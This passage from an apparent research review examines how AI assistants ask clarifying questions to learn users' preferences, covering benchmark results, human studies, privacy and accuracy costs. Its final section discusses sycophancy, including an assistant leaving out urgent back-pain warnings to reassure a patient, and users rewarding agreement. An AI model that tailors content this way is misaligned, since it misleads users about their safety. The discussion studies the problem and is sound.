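Newer models didn't do consistently better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, achieved 23% of its oracle gain on average, while o3-mini, from 2025, scored −9%. These percentages are relative to each model's own oracle gain, so they don't show which model wrote the best answers. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning has made recent models less adaptable. But o4-mini, which is also recent and trained this way, averaged 20% and beat its generic answer on all ten tasks.

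### Too few questions, or the wrong ones

The models could take five turns but asked about one and a half questions on average (the paper gives both 1.42 and 1.48). Asking more questions was associated with better alignment. The correlation was 0.445, so the number of questions accounts for about 20% of the variation in alignment. The improvement per question was about four times as large for Google's models as for Anthropic's.

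Li and colleagues conclude that models ask too few questions, but their prompt told the models to "start by asking one or two clarifying questions" and to "avoid interrogating the user". An average of about 1.5 questions is what we would expect from models that followed these instructions. A prompt that mentioned the limit of five might have led to more questions. Models can stop too early in other settings, as the trained questioners in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* did when they could choose when to stop.

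The correlation also doesn't show that asking more questions would have helped, because models that are good at tailoring answers might also ask more. Li and colleagues tested this more directly by making models ask exactly two, four or eight questions. Asking more made the answers fit users better on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, but worse on MATH-500 and MascQA. Asking too few questions may therefore explain some of the poor results in social reasoning, but it can't be the main problem in mathematics and science.

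Li and colleagues say that these runs, which fix the number of questions, separate the quality of the questions from the decision to stop. The harm in mathematics doesn't establish the "fundamental" incompatibility they see between handling preferences and formal reasoning, because a model that asks a set number of questions can still ask poor ones or use the replies badly.

The paper's examples show both problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku first asked Lan, the flower arranger, whether she wanted a step-by-step solution, which was useful. It then asked whether it had understood the percentages in the problem correctly. Gemini 1.5 Flash asked Tomoko, the factory inspector, what kind of test Remy, a character in the problem, had taken and whether Remy wanted a particular grade. Neither fact is in the problem, so the simulated user made up a math test. Asking eight questions like these would lengthen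 the conversation without revealing any of the user's preferences.

The final answer Lan received also got worse in ways unrelated to her reply. The generic answer ended by checking the result, but the answer given after the questions left out this check and explained less. It lost two points on each of four heavily weighted criteria, including explanation depth and support for trial and error. These losses lowered the overall score by 0.43 points, while improvements on other criteria raised it by only 0.17.

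The test procedure may have contributed to this. After a model had asked its questions and given an answer, it received another request for a complete final answer suited to the user. Haiku's second answer was partly a condensed version of its first. The generic condition had no second request, so some of the harm attributed to personalization could come from asking models to answer twice.

The oracle answers are evidence against a basic incompatibility. Given Lan's full profile, Haiku explained the same algebra with flowers and bouquets and scored far better than with its generic answer. A useful further test would be to give a model three or four true preferences with no conversation. If its answers in mathematics improved, the main problem would be the questions.

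### When several preferences are hidden

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues varied how many preferences a user had. They tested four fairly small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one task, a simulated user asked for advice on a topic such as travel or shopping and had one to three hidden preferences. The model could ask up to ten questions and wrote a new answer after each reply. It succeeded as soon as an answer satisfied every preference.

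Across the whole benchmark, which also included summarizing texts and the game of 20 Questions, success rates ranged from 32% to 98% and generally fell as the number of preferences rose. Part of this fall occurs because a model must satisfy every preference to succeed. If it satisfies each preference 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will satisfy one preference in 90% of conversations but all three in only 73%. The decline therefore doesn't prove that any single preference becomes harder to find.

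The topic mattered at least as much. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care, but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. The models also had an easier task than an assistant that asks a few questions and then answers once, because they got up to ten attempts at an answer.

Asking questions in a poor order can use up a limited number of questions before the model learns what matters. In one example, a visitor to Mumbai who avoids spicy food asked for restaurant recommendations. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, formality, and then dietary restrictions, and the third question revealed the preference. Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions of India, dishes from the region the user named, and local festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Its questions each followed naturally from the last reply, but together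 they covered very little.

Models didn't always use the preferences they found. The most common errors were neglecting a preference later in the conversation and applying it only partly in the answer. Allowing more questions wouldn't fix either error. Tsaknakis and colleagues also tried a more active simulated user, who could comment on a draft summary instead of answering the question. With this user, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent summaries rose from 64% to 100%. Models could evidently write what these users wanted once told clearly.

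### The cost in correct answers

In PrefDisco, the models answered 65.2% of problems correctly with no personalization, 61.8% when given the full profile, and 60.1% after asking questions. About two-thirds of the 5.1-point drop therefore occurred when the models had the full profile and asked no questions. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME but rose by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA.

On average, then, these models lost about five points of accuracy while achieving 7% of the possible improvement in fit. That is a poor trade for someone who wants help with mathematics. It matters a great deal whether the loss comes from a basic limit of the models or from how the researchers ran the test.

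Li and colleagues conjecture that it is a limit that comes from training. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models on mathematics problems with known answers, which may teach a model to rely on a few successful methods. A model that depends on calculus, for example, might make mistakes when a beginner needs a solution without it. This could be true of some problems, but personalization often doesn't require a new method. When Lan wanted flowers in her explanation, for example, the algebra stayed the same.

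The alignment results don't support the conjecture either. If training on mathematics made models rigid, OpenAI's reasoning models should be among the worst at adapting. On MATH-500, o4-mini had the best result of all 21 models (22%), and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which isn't a reasoning model, had the worst (−24%). This evidence is indirect because the results measure fit, not correctness. Also, o1-mini, another reasoning model, did badly.

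A simpler explanation is that the models followed their instructions. In both the oracle and elicitation conditions, they were told that they would be evaluated on how well the explanation fit the user's preferences, "so that is your primary goal". The generic condition had no such instruction. A model that puts style first may take less care with the solution. Researchers could test this by supplying the same profile and telling the model to put correctness first.

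A profile may also distract the model, whatever the profile contains. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions from mathematics, common-sense and general-knowledge benchmarks whose answers don't depend on who is asking. They added a profile with details such as age, job and health, or memories of earlier conversations, or both. Accuracy fell most when they added only the profile. An irrelevant profile doesn't call for a different way of solving a problem, so at least some of the lost accuracy can occur without the change of method that Li and colleagues describe.

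The gains in social reasoning may also have a simple cause. Ending the conversation with a request for a complete answer may have raised accuracy just because it made models choose an option, without improving their reasoning about people. Tomoko's generic answer counted as wrong because it rejected all three options, whereas the model picked one in the other two conditions.

A developer could probably avoid much of the loss in accuracy by calling the model twice, first to solve the problem without the profile and then to rewrite the explanation for the user. If accuracy stayed near 65%, that would mean the loss comes from doing both at once. This approach wouldn't help users who need a different method of solution, but the developer could handle those cases separately.

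### When an old preference may no longer hold

Assistants increasingly remember earlier conversations, but a saved preference may be out of date, so an assistant that knows a user well can still have a reason to ask. Suppose a user once said that she prefers savory food and now mentions that she has been exploring local bakeries. The assistant could recommend something savory, ask what she wants, or suggest one savory option and one sweet one.

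Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, first studied what people think an assistant should do. They showed annotators 500 conversations in five languages, each with possible replies that used different strategies. Three annotators judged each conversation. The table gives the percentage who chose each strategy when the user's preference was clear, was in doubt, or had changed.

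| Main strategy of the reply | Preference clear | In doubt | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the old preference | 90.4 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0 | 28.4 | 24.6 |
| Offer options without committing to one | 4.0 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| Switch to a new preference | 1.2 | 9.5 | 26.2 |

When a preference was in doubt, annotators chose a reply that mainly asked or checked something 55% of the time, and one that got on with the task the other 45%. Offering two options did almost as well as either kind of question. The annotators were judging someone else's conversation, so they didn't have to answer the questions themselves.

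Dey and colleagues used these choices to decide which strategies counted as suitable. When a preference is in doubt, the suitable strategies are to ask, check or offer options. They tested eight models on about 25,000 turns of simulated conversation. Replies were suitable 83.1% of the time when the preference was clear, but only 36.9% when it was in doubt and 47.9% when it had changed.

The best model, GPT-5.4, got 62% right when the preference was in doubt. Picking one of the five strategies at random would get 60%, since three count as suitable. Most models did much worse than chance because they kept acting on the old preference, which was the main strategy in 59% of replies. Only 18% of replies mainly asked for information.

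The scoring makes this look somewhat worse than it is. Many replies combined strategies, such as recommending a savory dish and then asking whether the user would like something sweet. Dey and colleagues counted only the most prominent strategy, so such a reply could fail even if it included a sensible question.

The same models could usually recognize a suitable reply. When the preference was in doubt, they picked a suitable reply from two suitable and two unsuitable ones 82.4% of the time, 45 points more often than they wrote one. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because guessing would be right half the time on the multiple-choice test. But guessing would help just as much when preferences were clear, and there the gap was only seven points.

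The models were also able to carry out a strategy. When the researchers told them which one to use, they used it on 95% of turns. Their problem was that they didn't usually choose the right one without being told.

The researchers tried explaining the strategies, supplying the user's preference history, telling models to reason step by step, showing examples, and picking the best of five replies, but none of these helped consistently. Showing examples increased suitable replies by 4.7% when a preference had changed but reduced them by 3.4% when the preference was clear. The models tended to become more cautious with everyone, including users whose preferences were clear.

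Training worked better. On four small open models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of suitable replies across all three situations from 48.0% to 55.5%, and adding another reward raised it to 65.5%. To compute this reward, a simple classifier used the model's internal activity at the start of a reply to estimate which strategy the model was about to use. The reward was higher when these estimates were close to the annotators' choices for that situation.

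### What happens when developers encourage questions

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models as agents that operate a simulated iPhone. Its 130 tasks leave out details that matter to the user. An agent can work out some of these details, such as which restaurant is "my usual", from a log of 3,051 past activities. It can learn others, such as how many people are coming to dinner tonight, only by asking. Most of the details it has to ask about are facts rather than preferences about an answer, but the agent still has to judge whether a question is necessary.

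By default, seven agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sent the user only 0.08 to 0.35 messages per task. The best, Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but asked for only 44% of the details it couldn't have known. It got everything right on 47.7% of tasks.

Sometimes an agent overlooked a missing detail. When a user wanted a round trip but gave no dates, one agent kept the dates the app had filled in. At other times an agent identified the missing detail but guessed instead of asking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking and then decided against it. Access to the user's history could reduce how much an agent asked. Qwen asked for 34% of the necessary details with no history and 21% with the full log, although the log contained none of them.

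Ning and colleagues then tried two models with a separate phase in which the agent had to look for gaps and ask about them before it started the task.

| | Sonnet 5, default | Sonnet 5, question phase | Qwen3.8-27B, default | Qwen3.8-27B, question phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary details that the agent asked for, % | 25.7 | 85.0 | 21.2 | 69.0 |
| Requests that were necessary, % | 60.4 | 42.5 | 70.6 | 60.9 |
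| Tasks with everything right, % | 39.2 | 53.8 | 26.2 | 35.4 |

The percentages imply that the tasks contained 113 necessary details. Claude Sonnet 5 made 48 requests for information by default, 29 of them necessary. With the question phase, it made 226, 96 of them necessary. Unnecessary requests rose from 19 to 130, an average of one per task, while fully successful tasks rose from 51 to 70. Claude Sonnet 5 thus made about nine more requests for each additional success, compared with about eight for Qwen.

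Nine short questions may be worth asking to avoid booking a flight on the wrong date, but they would be harder to justify if they only slightly improved the tone. The question phase also didn't help the agents tell necessary questions from unnecessary ones. Dey and colleagues found the same weakness when prompts made models more cautious.

Encouraging weaker models to ask questions can keep them from finishing the task. *ACCORD* (2026) tested five models on simulated shopping and travel booking. One prompt told the model to decide at every step whether it was still uncertain about the user's preferences. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that the share of trips it finished booking fell from 95.7% to 22.5%. The same prompt hardly changed the task scores of GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Sonnet sent the user more messages.

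*ACCORD* also includes preferences that no direct question can reveal, because the simulated user forms them only after seeing an option. For example, a runner might want carbon-fiber plates only after learning that some shoes have them. In the shopping tasks, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 out of 1 on required preferences that the user had but didn't mention, and 0.23 on those that an option had to trigger. A high score on unmentioned preferences doesn't show that a model is good at asking, since DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.71 on them but sent the user no messages in at least half of the shopping tasks it completed.

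*Beyond expert users* (2026) found a similar weakness in another shopping simulation. No model uncovered more than 54% of a shopper's preferences, even though the models used every available turn. They asked questions and showed products, but none volunteered an explanation of technical features, which a non-expert shopper would need to form a preference. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask the user to confirm something they had already stated clearly.

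Newer models show the same pattern. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 74 tasks to carry out in a web browser. In some runs the agent received the original instruction, and in others a simulated user made the request in their own words and could leave out details. Average task completion fell from 69% with the original instruction to 44% with the simulated user's request. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, which took points off even when the agent stopped because the user wanted it to. This happened in 11% of the cases that lost points.

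The agents could ask up to five questions per task but asked only 609 in 3,330 runs. Of those questions, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out.

Neither requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question nor showing it the user's profile recovered the lost performance. More questions could have fixed only part of the problem, because in 60% of the cases that lost points across the nine models, the agent had acted on what the user asked for and still got it wrong.

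## How real people respond to being asked

The main results on preferences about answer style, from PrefDisco and CAPE, rest on simulated users and a judge model. Simulated users have fixed profiles, understand every label and never lose patience, whereas real people misread questions, give careless replies and change their minds. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences. Li and colleagues write that their simulated users may not capture how people express what they want.

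Most of the evidence about people comes from related tasks, such as shopping, customer service and choosing between lotteries. People in these studies were usually willing to answer several questions and liked the result, but in one experiment they also checked the answer less carefully.

### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative and more like one another than the people were. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated users tended to try another approach. The same agent completed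 64% of the tasks with people and up to 78% with simulated users.

PrefDisco's passive user avoids part of this problem, but it is just as patient with a bad assistant. A real person might have complained or left when asked pointless questions like the ones Tomoko got about Remy.

Judge models differ from people too. GPT-5.1 rated the same customer-service conversations and overestimated how human-like the agent was by about 55% of the scale. A judge that overrates every answer equally would not distort the share of the oracle gain, because the formula subtracts the generic score, but one that favors answers that merely look personal would. Spohn and colleagues found signs of this when a model only pretended to know its user.

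Simulations may also be less accurate for some groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users substituted least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Large differences between methods are still likely to carry over to people. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, it roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the four models but predicted individual judgments poorly. CAPE's lead over an untrained questioner is about 55 percentage points, so it would probably hold in a test with people. Its lead over the population average is only about five points and depends on how individuals differ, which simulations get wrong.

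### Two questions before a recommendation

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with an answer after an assistant has asked them questions. Each of the 180 participants worked through three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, finding an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Half answered two questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away.

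Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. For instance, the smart lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could choose between installing it themselves and having someone else do it. The assistant asked about two of the three parts and followed the participant's choices in its answer. For the third part, it picked an option at random.

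Each participant received three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that the participant could install without help but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen while participants either accepted each answer unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed.

| Outcome | No questions | Two questions |
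|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time reviewing the answer, seconds | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Time deciding what to change, seconds | 81.0 | 60.4 |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged, % | 61 | 76 |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged, % | 39 | 52 |

All six differences were statistically significant, though some only barely. The effect on reviewing time was about half a standard deviation, and the effect on satisfaction was about a quarter. People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check the answer, but they didn't report more trust in the assistant. A developer who measured only satisfaction and trust would have missed the change in how carefully people checked.

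The questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones. People accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones by 22 percentage points without questions and by 24 with them. With questions, they accepted more answers of both kinds, so whether asking helps depends on how often the answers are correct and how bad it is to accept a faulty one. If accepting a faulty answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, asking is better by these figures when more than about 46% of answers are correct. If it is ten times as bad, about 90% have to be correct.

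People who had answered questions accepted more faulty answers than the other group did, mostly when the fault was in a part the questions had covered. They accepted 60% of answers with a fault there and 43% of answers with a fault elsewhere, while the other group accepted 39% of faulty answers. The people who had answered questions described the fault in a request for changes only 23% of the time when it was in a part the questions had covered, and 37% of the time when it was elsewhere.

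This experiment can't show whether the questions or the tailored answers caused these effects, because participants who answered questions also got answers that followed their choices. Answering questions may have made a topic feel settled, or a paragraph that followed the participant's own choice may have looked right at a glance. Participants had also already thought about two of the three parts, so they may have read faster. Researchers could separate these explanations by collecting people's preferences a week earlier and giving them a tailored answer without questions, or by asking the questions and ignoring the replies.

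The decisions were also imaginary, and the questions were about options such as who installs the lock, not the style of the answer. A question about brevity isn't paired with a firm requirement, so it might not distract people from any particular fault. It could still make them feel understood and read the whole answer less carefully. In PrefDisco, models solved fewer problems correctly after asking questions, so an assistant could make more mistakes while its user looks for them less. Users may not notice factual mistakes anyway. In a pilot for the lock experiment, six of 21 people spotted a broken requirement and one spotted a factual error.

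Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant run extra checks on the parts of an answer that its questions covered. The assistant could also ask the user afterward to compare the answer with a specific requirement. They tested neither idea.

### How many questions people will answer

CAPE's budget of five questions is small by the standards of product search. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) asked people to find an assigned product by answering questions with "yes", "no" or "not sure". People answered an average of 11 questions per product (median 7) when the system corrected their wrong replies, and 21 (median 14) when it used their replies unchanged. In a smaller study of the same kind, *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), 21 people answered an average of 15 questions, and 71% said they were willing to answer 10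 to 20.

An assistant that asks about style probably can't count on this much patience. The participants were paid crowd workers, and those in the study by Zou and colleagues saw 16 products after every reply, so they could see the search progressing. Someone with back pain who answers questions about tone sees no progress until the end. Patience also depended on how well the questions worked. When the system corrected wrong replies, 14% of people stopped because they were tired and 7% because the questions were irrelevant. When it didn't, 34% stopped because they were tired and 22% because the questions were irrelevant.

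Even though people had just read the product's description, they answered incorrectly 12% to 17% of the time and were unsure another 10% of the time. A few questions got wrong answers almost every time, perhaps because their wording was ambiguous. In the smaller study, under 2% of answers were wrong. The questions were about facts, and nobody knows how often people misreport their own preferences.

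Wrong replies can change what an assistant should do. In the earlier back-pain example, a yes to the question about references raised the probability that the user wanted a technical answer from 20% to 64%. If 15% of replies are the opposite of what the person means, the same yes raises it to only 42%, so a plain answer is still the better guess. CAPE treats every reply as true, so it would be too confident.

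Zou and colleagues excluded people who answered at random, so their study provides little evidence about carelessness. Among the remaining participants, the share of wrong replies stayed roughly constant as the questions went on. Carelessness is probably a greater risk when a developer collects the complete profiles that CAPE learns from, because each person may have to consider 20 to 30 criteria for a single task. Someone who gives every criterion the same level to finish quickly adds a false correlation between all of them. In PRISM, 33 of the 1,396 participants whom Chen and colleagues analyzed rated all seven qualities on a short list as equally important, though some may have meant it.

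### Stated preferences and actual choices

Participants rated the importance of those seven qualities, which included factuality, creativity and safety, before they saw any answers. Chen and colleagues tested whether these stated priorities matched the answers that people later rated highly. They first measured each quality with a simple feature of the text, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety. On average, people who said they cared more about a quality gave barely more weight to the matching feature. Adding the stated priorities to a pooled model didn't improve its predictions of people's choices.

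When the researchers instead measured the qualities by other participants' impressions, people who cared about a quality did give higher ratings to models that were considered strong on it. Their stated priorities were therefore meaningful, but they described an overall impression that a writer can't easily turn into instructions. For example, people saw longer answers as more factual and informative, so someone who asks for factual answers may be happiest with a longer one without ever mentioning length.

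Questions about concrete properties are probably more useful, as the requests about length in PRISM suggest. The solver can use an answer to "Do you want a paragraph or a page?" more easily than an answer to "How important is factuality to you?" Many of PrefDisco's criteria, such as "Conceptual Insight Prioritization", are closer to the factuality question.

In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, a model predicted 74% of a person's later choices from 13 earlier ones, and 71% from the person's written instructions. Choices worked better for about half the participants, and instructions for about a quarter. But when an AI wrote the instructions, they predicted about as well as the choices did. This suggests that an assistant could make up for some of what people fail to write themselves by supplying the wording in its question, although preferences about lotteries are much simpler than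 preferences about explanations.

Students can also like an answer without learning from it. PrefAlign would still give a good score to a short solution for a student who asked for one, even if the student then couldn't solve the next problem. Research on "learning styles" has found little good evidence that students learn more when teaching matches the style they prefer. A tutoring service would have to test its students on new problems to find out whether asking about style helps them learn.

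### Preferences that form when someone asks

CAPE assumes that a preference exists before the assistant asks about it. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein developed the opposing view that people often construct their preferences on the spot.

In well-known experiments from the early 1970s, people considered two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and one with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. A common explanation is that pricing a bet draws attention to the amount of money, while choosing makes the chance of winning more important. If people had one fixed ranking of the bets and reported it, both methods should have produced the same ranking.

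Something similar could happen with answer style. Suppose a user has never thought about how many worked examples an explanation should have. If asked to rate how much she wants examples from 1 to 5, she might say 4 because examples sound useful. If shown two sample answers, she might pick the one without examples because it is shorter. Neither reply has to be a mistake, because she may not have had a preference beforehand.

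If preferences form this way, the profile that CAPE tries to discover depends partly on how the assistant asks. An early question can also affect later replies, so the order matters. The user may have no level for the prediction to match on the ten criteria that the assistant never asks about. Boutilier's formulation treats replies as noisy, but this solves only part of the problem. Random errors average out if the assistant asks several times, but the effect of a particular wording doesn't.

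The best reply is that a constructed preference can still guide an answer, as long as the user likes the result. The smart-lock experiment offers some support. The researchers assigned the decisions, so participants presumably formed many of their preferences on the spot. Yet those who answered questions asked for changes based on preference in 11% of cases, compared with 19% in the other group. Some preferences also outlast the conversation in which people express them, as the requests about length in PRISM did.

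A developer could test how much the form of a question matters by asking the same people about one criterion twice, once with a rating and once with a pair of samples. When a person's two replies differ, the assistant could write an answer based on each and let the person choose. If people consistently preferred the answers based on samples, that would be a good reason to use samples, whether or not they had a true preference before being asked.

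### Privacy and consent

Users' answers to questions about style can also reveal their background or feelings. A request for very plain language may suggest limited schooling, and a request for reassurance about a diagnosis suggests fear. A belief model then adds preferences the user never mentioned.

People seem to care how a system learns about them. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that participants viewed personalization more favorably when it used their stated preferences or their judgments of answers than when it used inferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. CAPE is somewhere in between, because it makes inferences from stated preferences.

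Asking users questions can be more private than relying on their past conversations, because an assistant can delete the replies once it has answered, whereas past conversations have to be stored. Bose and colleagues write that CAPE's inference runs locally to protect privacy, which is plausible for such a small model. In their tests, however, they then sent the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which runs on a company's servers, so the profile did not stay local.

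They also call for consent and for the removal of identifying details. To give meaningful consent, users would need to know how long the system keeps their profile and whether it will use it to make predictions about other people. They should also be able to skip a question and still get an answer. Someone who urgently needs medical advice isn't free to refuse if the assistant won't continue without a reply.

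### Matching a style or telling people what they want to hear

A patient with back pain might ask for a reassuring answer. The assistant could reasonably begin by saying that most low back pain isn't due to a serious problem. But it would be dangerous to leave out the symptoms that need urgent care, such as sudden loss of bladder control, to avoid frightening the patient. The answer could be reassuring and entirely true with or without those symptoms.

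A sensible rule is that a user's preferences may change the wording, order and depth of an answer, but not its conclusions or essential warnings. Developers could check this by listing the points every answer to a question must include, then generating answers for users in the same circumstances with very different preferences. If the answers for users who prefer reassurance leave out warnings more often, the assistant is changing the content as well as the style.

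PrefAlign can't detect this problem because it measures fit, not correctness. An answer without the warning might even score higher on reassurance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for sycophancy. They also want preferences to affect what an answer includes and omits, which makes it harder to say where adaptation should stop.

Users' ratings aren't a reliable check either, since participants in PRISM-X rewarded sycophancy and attempts to build a relationship with them. Kirk and colleagues warn that both could be harmful in the long term. Users may give a high rating because they liked the explanation or because they liked hearing agreement, and training on ratings alone doesn't separate the two reasons. Asking directly about length or technical detail avoids some of this confusion, because the assistant can act on the reply without agreeing with the user about anything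 else.
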